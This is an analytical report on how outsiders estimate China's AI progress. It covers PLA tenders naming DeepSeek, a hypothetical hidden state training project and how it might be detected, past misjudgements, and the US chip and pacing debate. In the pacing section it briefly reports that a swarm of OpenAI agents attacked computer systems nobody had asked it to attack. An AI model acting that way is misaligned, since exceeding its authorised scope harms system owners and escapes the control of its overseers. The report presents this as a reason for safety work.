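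A tender shows what a unit wanted when it published the notice. A company still has to bid, win, deliver a working product and persuade the unit to keep using it. CSET's *Pulling Back the Curtain on China's Military-Civil Fusion* covers 2,857 AI-related contract awards from the same two years, won by 1,560 organisations. If the two datasets cover the same purchases, more than two-thirds of the notices never led to a published award. The PLA may have cancelled some of those projects and classified others. In November 2024 it asked for robot dogs that would scout together and clear explosives, but Reuters could not determine whether anyone had supplied them, according to the Taipei Times (2025).

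The notices are also hard to check. CSET quotes them without citations because they are sensitive and no longer online. They omit classified purchases, so a subject absent from them could still be a priority.

### DeepSeek in military tenders

Notices that name a well-known model attract the most attention. Jamestown Foundation's *DeepSeek Use in PRC Military and Public Security Systems* counted dozens of documents asking for DeepSeek-based tools in the six months to autumn 2025, on a PLA platform that posts about 25,000 notices a day. Fifty such documents would be about one in 90,000 of the notices posted in that period. At 25,000 a day, though, the platform would post as many notices in 34 days as Datenna collected in more than five years, so the daily figure probably includes many notices that Datenna doesn't count.

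Many of the jobs were office work. McFaul and Bresnick's *The National Security Case for Limiting China's Access to Advanced U.S. Compute* reports that in August 2025 a unit wanted a DeepSeek model for translation, question answering, drafting documents and analysing flight paths. Other jobs were closer to combat. One notice requested a DeepSeek-based system for commanding groups of unmanned vehicles, and in March 2025 a unit in Anhui asked for a cyber range (a training environment for hackers and defenders) that would use DeepSeek for "intelligent attack" and "intelligent penetration".

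In November 2026, two committees of the US House of Representatives quoted the same two phrases from a notice dated 10 July, according to IANS's *China's military sought DeepSeek for cyber drills* (2026). The two accounts may describe the same project, so adding them together could count it twice. The committees did not identify any live operation in which the PLA had used DeepSeek.

A notice that names DeepSeek doesn't show that the company helped the PLA, because any unit can download the weights. Evidence of direct contact is rarer. The committees reported that people associated with a military cyber-intelligence unit had visited Z.ai's headquarters several times, most recently in August 2026. The committees had "moderate confidence" that the visits indicated a channel between the unit and the company, but did not report what the visitors discussed.

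The hardware in the notices is modest. In May 2025 a PLA laboratory asked for sixteen H100s to support research with a 70-billion-parameter DeepSeek model and a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model. The DeepSeek model was almost certainly one of the small models distilled from R1. Sixteen H100s running for 90 days at 35% of peak speed would perform about 4×10²² FLOP, roughly a seventy-fifth of the compute used to pre-train DeepSeek-V3. That is enough to run and adjust a model, but not to pre-train a competitive one. McFaul and Bresnick found hundreds of requests for advanced American AI hardware between 2023 and 2026, but say they can't assess the scale of the PLA's use from the documents.

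Small chip purchases are also easy to miss. C4ADS's *AI Chips Fact Sheet* (2026) notes that Chinese universities and research institutes often include restricted Nvidia chips in large orders with many other products, and that some of these buyers obscured ties to military and intelligence bodies.

### From a model to a weapon

Even a confirmed purchase of DeepSeek would be weak evidence of what the military can do in the field. A system that finds ships, for example, also depends on its sensors, its radio links, the data engineers used to adapt the model, and whether officers trust it. TechCentral's *How Beijing’s army of robot dogs and AI drones could redefine warfare* (2025) reports that the state arms maker Norinco unveiled a vehicle powered by DeepSeek in February 2025. Norinco said the vehicle could carry out combat-support tasks by itself at 50 km/h. The unveiling is evidence that the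 vehicle is for sale, but repeat orders, maintenance contracts or courses for operators would be better evidence that units use it.

PLA researchers disagree about DeepSeek. Some engineers and military institutes support its use, but others worry about unstable answers, small test samples and leaked data. According to the Jamestown Foundation, writers at the Army Artillery and Air Defence Academy considered R1 too large for small unmanned platforms and the "more compact" V3 better suited, although V3 sometimes assigned targets too aggressively. But DeepSeek made R1 by training V3 further, so they have the same number of parameters. The writers either meant smaller versions of the models or had not tried to install either one.

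Papers and patents have the same weakness and are often out of date. Reuters' review of more than 80 Chinese papers and patents on distillation, which C4ISRNET carried, draws on research in *Chinese Research Details Distillation for Military Use* (Cheung, 2026). In one paper from 2025, researchers in PLA Unit 96941, a military intelligence and cyber unit, described using OpenAI's GPT-3.5 to summarise software code. They then trained a Chinese model on the summaries so that it could run inside military networks, according to MyJoyOnline's copy of the story. GPT-3.5 had been public since 2022. The method matters more than the date because it gives the military a private model that outsiders cannot test.

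American government reports mostly describe opportunities for the PLA. In December 2025 the Pentagon told Congress that language models were useful for cyber operations, decision-making and influence campaigns, and that cooperation with companies gave the PLA "an opportunity" to build commercial advances into its systems, according to DefenseScoop's *New Pentagon report on China’s military notes Beijing’s progress on LLMs* (2025). The report's account of Chinese AI covered 2024. The Pentagon also said in the report that smugglers had likely supplied DeepSeek and Huawei with American chips for projects of potential military significance, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025). In November 2026 a commission of the US Congress said the PLA was actively seeking Nvidia's most advanced chips, according to UA.News' *US Commission Says China Seeks Nvidia Chips for Military AI* (2026). Officials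 may have classified evidence that the PLA has gone further, but the public can't assess it.

### Why the best public model is a lower bound

McFaul and Bresnick write that, to their knowledge, China's most capable models are built by commercial laboratories rather than the government. Outsiders see only what those laboratories release. The best public Chinese model is therefore a lower bound on what Chinese developers can build, and they may already have built a better one.

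Outsiders can't download closed models such as Alibaba's Qwen4-Max or ByteDance's largest Seed models, but they can pay to use them and score the answers. They can't test unreleased models, which only the company's own staff use. Every laboratory has unreleased models for at least a few weeks, because it tunes and safety-tests a model between the end of pre-training and the launch.

American laboratories also hold models back, as Anthropic did with Mythos Preview. Release dates therefore give an accurate measure of the gap only if both countries hold models back for equally long. If Chinese public models trail American ones by seven months, but American companies wait three months before releasing a model and Chinese companies wait one, the gap between the laboratories is nine months.

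Chinese laboratories would have to hold their models back seven months longer than American ones do to be secretly level with them. Their release record makes that unlikely. Moonshot launched a new Kimi model in April, July and October 2026, and a company that kept a much better one to itself would lose customers and investors to its rivals. Luong argues that Chinese firms gain from publishing because wide adoption helps them improve their models. Commercial pressure would have less effect on a model built for the state, or one that Beijing had told a company not to release.

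### The arithmetic of a hidden project

A state project could in principle be much larger than anything Chinese companies have published. Suppose it had 100,000 H100-equivalents for 90 days, at the 35% of peak speed that DeepSeek's chips reached in V3's pre-training:

100,000 chips × 7.8 million seconds × 9.9×10¹⁴ FLOP per second × 0.35 ≈ 2.7×10²⁶ FLOP

This is about twelve times the middle estimate for Kimi K3's pre-training, and about half of what Epoch AI attributes to Grok 4. Huawei's chips would probably do worse. Cunningham's assumptions for LongCat-2.0 (30% of peak speed, with training progressing only 40–75% of the time) give 0.9 to 1.7×10²⁶ FLOP, still four to eight times the K3 estimate.

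If the final run took a fifth of the project's computing, as Cunningham assumes, the same chips would need about fifteen months for the whole project. It could take longer, because American laboratories now use far more computing for post-training than for pre-training. Qian cites a SemiAnalysis estimate that post-training's share of OpenAI's and Anthropic's combined computing rose from about 5% in early 2024 to a projected 55% in late 2026, while pre-training's share fell from 67% to 7%. At that ratio, the project would need another two years for post-training. A state that copied published methods could skip some of this work. Post-training is also easier to hide, since separate copies of the model can run practice tasks at different sites.

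### What the project would leave visible

Researchers who study how governments could verify an AI agreement have asked what a secret training run would give away. Akash Wasil and colleagues, in *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024), list five methods that need little or no cooperation from the suspected country: satellite and other remote sensing, energy monitoring, customs data, financial intelligence and whistleblowers. For a project of 100,000 H100-equivalents, they would have roughly this to work with:

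| Trace | Size | Difficulty for outsiders |
|---|---|---|
| Chips | 100,000 H100s, 130,000 Ascend 910Cs or about 200,000 Ascend 950s | Far smaller than the error in any national count |
| Electricity for servers | 85 MW with Nvidia's newest chips, 210 MW with 910Cs | Normal for a large commercial site |
| Buildings | About four like Huawei's at Horinger | Visible, but their purpose isn't |
| Chips and servers, cost | About $3.5 billion | Small beside a defence budget of about $250 billion |
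| Staff | A few hundred specialists | Few outsiders track them |

The electricity figures are scaled from Epoch AI's estimates for Colossus 2 and Horinger. The cost comes from Pilz and colleagues, who estimate that the hardware for xAI's first Colossus, with 200,000 chips, cost $7 billion.

Outsiders could not detect the project by counting chips. ChinaTalk's 90% interval for smuggled chips alone spans more than a million H100-equivalents. China's official total for computing power is about 2.3 million H100-equivalents higher than the total at publicly identified sites. If all of that computing power exists, the difference is enough for more than twenty projects of this size.

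Satellites would be more likely to reveal a secret data centre, since 210 MW of cooling is hard to hide. But the government would not need one. It could take over part of a commercial data centre without changing what satellites see, or divide the work among several ordinary sites. Yonadav Shavit, in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023), proposed that chips occasionally save a snapshot of the model they are training, so that inspectors could later check what the chips had been used for. This would require changes to the chips and China's consent, which it has not given.

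Researchers may be the best source of evidence about a secret project. It would need people who had already trained large models, and China has few of them. According to Qian, DeepSeek had about a twentieth of Anthropic's headcount at the end of 2025. If a hundred DeepSeek staff moved to a secret project, their names would disappear from new papers, and some colleagues would know why. Departures from DeepSeek are unusually easy to track because it puts an asterisk beside the names of authors who have left. Outsiders would still have to check the author lists, and a company could stop publishing them.

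### The supercomputers missing from the Top500

China has already kept large computers off public lists. In 2021 it had two exascale computers, which perform at least 10¹⁸ operations per second on 64-bit numbers. They were Tianhe-3 and a new Sunway system often called OceanLight, and their owners submitted neither to the Top500. The US government had put seven Chinese supercomputing organisations on the Entity List in April 2021, and outsiders usually think the owners were trying to avoid more sanctions.

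In October 2021 the news site The Next Platform reported that both machines were running and that the Sunway system had passed one exaflop on the Top500's test that March. A month later, a Chinese team won the Gordon Bell Prize, a leading award in supercomputing, for simulating a quantum computer on the Sunway machine. The team's paper reported using 41,932,800 processor cores, or 107,520 processors with 390 cores each. Later papers put each processor's peak at about 14 trillion 64-bit operations per second, which gives 1.5 exaflops for the whole machine.

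Outsiders were right that the machines existed, that China had built them with its own processors, and that it had reached exascale about a year before the United States officially did with Frontier in May 2022. They were less accurate about the details. The first reports put the Sunway machine's peak at about 1.3 exaflops, which was somewhat too low, and later reports put Tianhe-3 at about 2 exaflops, well above the early figure. Outsiders also expected a third machine, from the company Sugon, which did not appear on schedule.

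This is the best precedent for a secret Chinese lead, since the official ranking put the wrong country first for about a year. But it is limited evidence that outsiders would detect a military AI project. They could calculate the machine's speed because academics used it and wanted to publish, and engineers on a military project would have no such reason. The Sunway machine was also a much smaller undertaking. It reached 4.4 exaflops in the quantum simulation using lower-precision numbers, about the 16-bit peak of 4,400 H100s. Its processors used ordinary memory, whereas leading AI chips need scarce high-bandwidth memory.

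### Is a secret lead likely?

Public evidence doesn't rule out a hidden project with 100,000 H100-equivalents, but a project of that size probably wouldn't put China ahead. Matching the estimated computing used for Grok 4, which xAI released in July 2025, would take about 190,000 H100-equivalents running for 90 days. If an unpublished American run has kept up with the fivefold annual growth that Epoch AI estimates for frontier models, matching it in the same time by mid-2026 would have taken about 930,000. That is more than a third of China's official total, which includes chips unsuitable for training. Outsiders would probably notice if the country's AI companies lost that many.

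A secret project might use better methods to make up for having less computing power, but it would have to develop them with fewer experiments than the American laboratories run. Because Chinese companies publish many of their methods, a state project could easily keep up with DeepSeek. Getting far ahead of it would take discoveries that nobody at the commercial laboratories had made or leaked.

Chip shortages at known laboratories such as DeepSeek are weaker evidence against a secret state project than they seem. If China had 100,000 good chips to spare, it would probably have given some to its best developers, but the shortages could also mean that the state had taken the chips for itself. The limits on Huawei's output and on memory are better evidence because they apply to the state as well. Qian similarly argues that China generates about twice as much electricity as the United States,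 which helps it run inefficient chips, but that power can't replace the advanced chips and memory it lacks.

American officials would have had good reason to announce a secret Chinese lead if they had found one. Instead, the Pentagon's report described American models as leading the field, and officials have since focused on distillation and smuggling. They could be keeping such a discovery secret to protect their sources, but that would be strange while they are campaigning for tighter controls.

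The first sign of a project on Huawei chips might be a gap between production and known deliveries. If factories made the 1.5 million chips that Epoch AI estimates for 2026 but known customers received several hundred thousand fewer, the rest would be unaccounted for. Analysts would need much better delivery data to rely on this sign, because a gap of that size could currently be an error in either number.

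## Past estimates and the decisions based on them

Several older judgements about Chinese AI were wrong, some because they overestimated it and others because they underestimated it. Those judgements are now easy to check, but nobody outside China can yet check whether a hidden project exists.

### Wu Dao 2.0 and BaGuaLu

In June 2021 the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence presented Wu Dao 2.0, which had ten times as many parameters as OpenAI's GPT-3. Feng reported in the South China Morning Post that it surpassed Google's and OpenAI's models. Engadget's *China's gigantic multi-modal AI is no one-trick pony* described it as seemingly able to do everything GPT-3 could and more.

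People took the parameter count for a lead because researchers had found in 2020 that language models improve predictably as they grow. But a larger model only improves that way if its developers also give it enough data and computing. Ding and Xiao (2023), in *Recent Trends in China's Large Language Model Landscape*, reviewed 26 Chinese models from 2020 to 2022 for the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a research institute. Their figures show how little the parameter counts revealed:

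| Model | Developer | Total parameters | Training computing (GPT-3 = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | OpenAI | 175 billion | 1 |
| PanGu-α | Huawei and partners | 207 billion | About 0.2 |
| Yuan 1.0 | Inspur | 245 billion | 1.1 |
| M6-10T | Alibaba | 10 trillion | Less than 0.02 |
| BaGuaLu | Tsinghua University and partners | 14.5 trillion | Not listed |

Huawei's team stopped training PanGu-α after 40 billion tokens, while the computing used for GPT-3 implies that it was trained on about 300 billion. M6-10T was a mixture of experts, which saved computing, and Alibaba's engineers saved more by first training one set of parameters shared by many layers and then giving each layer its own copy.

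Ding and Xiao found that Wu Dao 2.0 was a series of models, including the language model CPM-2, the 4-billion-parameter image generator CogView, and M6, a model for text and images from Alibaba and Tsinghua. Some of these were good for their time. CPM-2 beat Google's mT5 on many tasks, and CogView's developers reported better results than OpenAI's DALL-E. But nobody published a paper that clearly described a model with 1.75 trillion parameters. Ding remarked in *What We Get Wrong About AI & China* that by mid-2023 nobody talked about Wu Dao 2.0 any more.

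Most foreign coverage of the announcement overlooked a useful signal, the team behind the project. Tsinghua University's *A big new player in large-scale natural-language AI* identifies the project's leader as Professor Tang Jie, who is also associated with Z.ai. An earlier Wu Dao release, in March 2021, included an 11-billion-parameter model called GLM, the name Z.ai still uses. Outsiders would have learned more by following the team than by comparing parameter counts.

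BaGuaLu reported an even larger parameter count in April 2022. Researchers from Tsinghua, the Beijing Academy, Alibaba and Zhejiang Lab used about nine-tenths of the new Sunway supercomputer, which its owners had kept off the Top500. They trained a model with 14.5 trillion parameters and reported that the system could handle 174 trillion, which they compared to the number of connections in a human brain. Ding and Xiao's text describes a trained model of 174 trillion parameters, but their table gives 14.5 trillion and treats 174 trillion as a capacity.

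BaGuaLu tested whether the machine could hold and update a model of that size. It was not meant to produce a useful model, and the survey lists no benchmark results for it. The team reported a speed of more than one exaflop in lower-precision arithmetic. At that speed, training GPT-3 would take about four days. Outsiders who read BaGuaLu as a "brain-scale" AI overrated the model, but those who dismissed it could easily have overlooked how powerful the computer was.

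Engineers now emphasise speed and utilization more than model size. *BaGuaLu-2* (October 2026) describes training software tested on up to 12,288 GPUs with a GLM model of only 423 billion parameters, about 30 billion of them active. It reports a speed of 2.0 exaflops and an average utilization of 32.9% of peak. At that speed, the arithmetic for DeepSeek V4-Pro's pre-training would take about eight weeks.

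### "Years, not months"

By 2023 the mood had reversed. ChatGPT came out in November 2022, and in March 2023 China's science minister, Wang Zhigang, said that China "must wait" for comparable results, according to The Nation's *China's Race to Become an AI Superpower*. Baidu launched its ChatGPT rival, Ernie Bot, with prerecorded examples.

In their April survey, Ding and Xiao called the best Chinese models "not far behind" the West. In June they and Helen Toner of CSET wrote in *The Illusion of China's AI Prowess* (2023), for Foreign Affairs, that China was "years, not months" behind. Chinese researchers had told them that the lag was at least two or three years. The two judgements are closer than they sound. Ding said the same month that Chinese laboratories had matched GPT-3 after one and a half to two years, a gap that could be called either "not far" or "years". The comparison had also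 changed, because OpenAI had released GPT-4 in March.

The evidence was better than a parameter count. Only three of the 26 models in the survey were explicitly trained without Nvidia chips. Alibaba had planned to train one model for 120 days but cut the run to 35. Ding had also found no Chinese paper on training a large language model with human feedback, the technique that turned GPT-3 into a useful assistant. He thought the technique might depend on know-how that papers don't convey.

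Even so, the lag was much shorter than two or three years. A Chinese model passed GPT-4 in May 2024, 14 months after GPT-4 came out. The forecast was wrong for three reasons. The survey covered laboratories that had published by 2022, so it missed DeepSeek and Moonshot, which both started in 2023. Chinese companies could still buy Nvidia's H800 until October 2023, and DeepSeek trained V3 on those chips. Know-how also spread faster than Ding expected.

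The essay also compared Chinese developers to a slower cyclist in the leaders' slipstream, who would slow down if the leaders did. That claim is untested because the leaders have sped up, but it matters a great deal to the debate about whether American laboratories can slow down without losing their lead.

### The R1 shock

DeepSeek released R1 on 20 January 2025. A week later Nvidia's shares fell 17% in a day, erasing almost $600 billion of its market value. Investors had seen a Chinese model close to OpenAI's best public one and a training cost of under $6 million, and concluded that AI companies would need far fewer chips.

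Investors who sold Nvidia's shares over DeepSeek's low reported training cost had treated the cost of one final run as the cost of the whole programme. DeepSeek had already published that figure in V3's report in December. The investors had also assumed that cheaper AI would reduce demand for chips, but people used much more AI as it became cheaper. Nvidia's shares had passed their old price by the summer, and nearly two years later DeepSeek itself was short of chips.

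The political conclusion was that America had lost, or nearly lost, its lead. R1 came out about four months after OpenAI's o1-preview, so China was still behind, but by much less than the 2023 essay had suggested. The host of the Sinica Podcast blamed the surprise on American confidence that technological innovation was "ours to lead".

In April 2026, DeepSeek estimated that V4 was three to six months behind the frontier. That was about the same lag as R1's, but the reaction was muted, as the Council on Foreign Relations' *DeepSeek V4 Signals a New Phase in the U.S.-China AI Rivalry* (2026) noted. The size of a market fall therefore depends mostly on what investors had expected and is a poor measure of the lag.

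### Kimi K3 in July 2026

Moonshot's K3 ranked third on the Artificial Analysis index shortly after its launch, behind one model each from Anthropic and OpenAI. *As US-Chinese AI model gap narrows, what next for Washington?* (Chow, 2026) reported that the American lead had "seemingly shrunk from months to weeks for the first time". Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, told Chow, "I don't think anybody truly knows what's going on."

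The inference was reasonable on that index, where the lag was about six weeks. On Epoch AI's broader index the lag was about five months, and in the joint British and American tests K3 was far behind in hacking. ABC News' *As the world debates the risks of AI* (2026) reported that K3 had dropped to ninth place by mid-September. Commentators in July had relied on one index, measured just after a Chinese release and just before several American ones.

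K3's fall to ninth place can also mislead. Its ability had not changed, and the eight models above it came from only four companies, all American. A company that publishes three versions of a strong model pushes a rival down three places, so rank is a poor measure of how far behind the rival is.

### Chip rules and limits on Chinese models

The US government uses estimates of Chinese computing to decide which chips companies may sell to China. In 2025 Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said that China was "right behind us" and "very, very close". He was also lobbying President Trump to allow sales of the H20, and warned that Nvidia would otherwise lose $5.5 billion. Blablová and Rahman (2025), in *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute*, written for Epoch AI, agreed that Chinese chips were improving quickly. The best Western chip was about ten times as fast as the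 best Chinese one in 2018 and about three times as fast in 2025. But Huang was comparing progress in chip design, while Blablová and Rahman also counted chips. They expected China to stay at least one generation behind because it could not make enough chips and its software was unreliable.

The number of chips matters more for a decision about sales. If all of Huawei's 2025 chips were 910Cs, Kessler's ceiling of 200,000 is about 150,000 H100-equivalents and Epoch AI's later estimate of 800,000 is about 600,000. Selling China a million H20s would have added 150,000, which is equal to Huawei's supply for the year by Kessler's estimate but only a quarter of it by Epoch AI's. An official who relied on the low figure would have overestimated what a ban on H20s could achieve, at least for training.

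Estimates of the gap also don't settle which policy to choose. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations cited the seven-month American lead in April 2026 as evidence that export controls were working, and argued that closing their loopholes could extend the lead to years. That evidence is weaker than it looks, because Epoch AI's estimate of the average gap since 2023 is also seven months, and nobody can observe how large the gap would have been without controls. Huang thought China was close and wanted fewer restrictions, but someone who agreed with him about the gap could just as well call for tighter ones.

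Washington is also considering limits on Chinese models inside the United States. In August 2026 a former State Department official set out the options in Just Security. The Commerce Department can restrict foreign technology that it considers a security risk. It banned the products of the Russian antivirus maker Kaspersky in 2024 and restricted connected cars from China and Russia in January 2025. It could similarly bar American firms from hosting models from Moonshot alone or from all Chinese developers. The official opposed a quick ban because nobody can recall weights already downloaded. The official wanted the government to publish tests first and base any restrictions on them.

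The gap in months is a poor guide to whether to ban a model. Michael Horowitz, another fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations, argued that a second-best model can spread widely if it is cheap and open. A model six months behind the frontier may suit most businesses, so a ban would deprive them of a useful product. A security flaw in the model would matter regardless of its ranking.

### Whether American laboratories can afford to slow down

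In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published in September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive proposed slowing AI development so that safety work can keep up (Amodei, 2026). His reasons were that AI had begun to speed up the building of its own successors and that a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked computer systems that nobody had asked it to attack. Amodei wants evaluators inside the laboratories, coordination among companies in democratic countries, and eventually an agreement that includes China.

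The argument about China is that if American companies slow down and Chinese ones don't, the American lead shrinks. Once the total delay exceeds the lead, Chinese projects pull ahead, which Amodei considers very dangerous. On this argument, the lead limits how long the delay can be, so democracies should make the lead as large as possible. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development* reports that Amodei backs controls on chips and chipmaking equipment, better protection against the theft of models, and measures against distillation.

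With a seven-month lead, American laboratories could work at half speed for 14 months before Chinese ones caught up, if the Chinese kept up their pace. This would delay American progress by seven months. Amodei wrote that "an extra year or two" could greatly reduce the risk, so the present lead would provide only about a third to a half of that time. The rest would have to come from a wider lead or from Chinese restraint.

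In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published in November, Amodei rejected a pause as infeasible and undesirable and outlined a law with speed limits. One limit would require developers to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. A single wait fits easily within seven months, but three would take six to nine months.

All of this assumes that Chinese laboratories would keep their pace if American ones slowed down. If they depend on American models and papers, as the cyclist comparison implies, they would slow down too, and the lead would shrink less, or not at all if they slowed as much as the Americans did. Amodei can't easily claim both that Chinese progress depends significantly on distilling American models and that it would continue unchanged if those models improved more slowly. If the dependence is only partial, some risk would remain,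 and the Chinese laboratories could use the delay to become more independent.

Trump opposes a slowdown because he thinks America has to keep its lead and "whoever wins AI wins", according to Kumari (2026) in *AI slow down*. By that reasoning, America shouldn't slow down however large its lead is.

Qian, who studies Chinese AI at GovAI, thinks that many people in Washington would act the same way even if they accepted Amodei's logic. Several told Qian that the United States should get further ahead so that it would feel comfortable slowing down, but nobody had a clear answer when Qian asked how far ahead would be enough. Qian blames six beliefs about Chinese strengths: talent, electricity, data, commercial use, the popularity of open-weight models, and the spread of AI through the economy. People who rely on these beliefs can always find a reason why a lead in model ability isn't enough.

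Qian argues that several of the beliefs have weak factual support. Of 100 Chinese-origin AI researchers at American institutions in 2019, 87 were still at American institutions in 2025. Chinese text makes up only about 1.1% of the web, and companies such as Tencent keep their platforms closed to outsiders, so Chinese and American laboratories pre-train largely on the same data. Ding said in 2023 that many Western observers had made a similar mistake by taking China's 2017 plan to become an AI leader as proof that it already was one.

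Qian is right that nobody has named a sufficient lead, and it is hard to see how a measurement could satisfy people who haven't said what they would accept. But under Amodei's rule, the length of the delay determines the lead needed, and today's lead is enough for a delay of two or three months. The rule is hard to apply mainly because leads are uncertain. Estimates of the gap in 2026 mostly fall between four and ten months. If American laboratories delayed for ten months and the true lead was four, Chinese laboratories would end up six months ahead. If the American laboratories delayed for only four months and the true lead was ten, they would unnecessarily give up six months of safety work.

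In *The Race to What?*, Bauschard (2026) questions whether a Chinese lead would be so dangerous, asking how a small advantage in models would turn into military domination. Bauschard also asks how China would react if the United States gained the overwhelming advantage that Amodei wants. A government that expects to fall permanently behind might hide its work or refuse an agreement, so widening the lead could make the final step of Amodei's plan harder.

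### The cost of each error

Overestimating China makes it seem necessary to hurry. In May 2023 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, warned senators that regulation could slow American industry so much that China would progress faster. Toner, Xiao and Ding wrote their essay partly to answer this argument, and compared it to the "missile gap" of the late 1950s, when American officials based policy on inflated estimates of Soviet missiles. Photographs from early spy satellites helped to end the scare in 1961, when American intelligence cut its estimate to between 10 and 25 launchers. Satellites can't settle how advanced China's AI is in the same way, because they show buildings but not what a model can do.

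If the same mistake happened today, American companies might shorten safety tests to stay ahead of a rival that was further behind than they thought. Releasing models sooner would also speed up the rival's progress, if Chinese laboratories distil whatever American companies release.

An underestimate causes harm more slowly. The 2023 essay mentioned that Chinese groups could legally rent advanced chips from American cloud companies. A government that believed China was two or three years behind had little reason to restrict these rentals quickly, and the Commerce Department did not issue a rule aimed at them until November 2026. ChinaTalk estimates that a third of China's best computing was rented by then. There is no proof that the low estimates caused the delay, and cloud companies also had a commercial interest in the rentals.

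Low estimates can also make weak export controls look effective. Officials who believed Kessler's figure would credit the controls with causing a larger shortage than actually existed.

### Who makes the estimates

Nearly everyone who publishes an estimate of Chinese AI gains or loses something from how people read it:

| Producer | Example | What is at stake |
|---|---|---|
| US government | Kessler: at most 200,000 Huawei chips in 2025 | The case for its own export controls |
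| US laboratories | Anthropic: Chinese progress depends in significant part on American models | Competition with Chinese firms, and the rules they themselves will face |
| Nvidia | Huang: China is "right behind us" | Sales in China |
| Chinese firms | DeepSeek: three to six months behind | Customers, funding and access to chips |
| Investors | The fall in Nvidia's shares after R1 | The value of what they own |
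| Press | Chow: a lead of weeks | Readers, and sometimes an owner's business |
| Independent institutes | Epoch AI: seven months on average | Reputation, funding and influence on policy |

An American laboratory can have conflicting interests in how close China appears. If it wants tighter chip controls, it benefits when China looks close behind. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) quoted Amodei in January describing China as the country most likely to surpass the United States. But a laboratory about to sell shares, as Anthropic was in the autumn, also wants investors to believe its lead is safe. The South China Morning Post disclosed in Chow's article that it is owned by Alibaba, one of the two companies whose new models had prompted the story.

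Independent institutes have less financial stake in the answer, but they have made mistakes too. Ding, Xiao and Toner overstated China's lag while arguing for regulation, and Blablová and Rahman reported a Huawei production target for 2025 that was half of what Epoch AI later estimated the company had made. But the institutes usually publish their reasoning, so outsiders can find the faulty input, which nobody outside Kessler's department can do with his figure.
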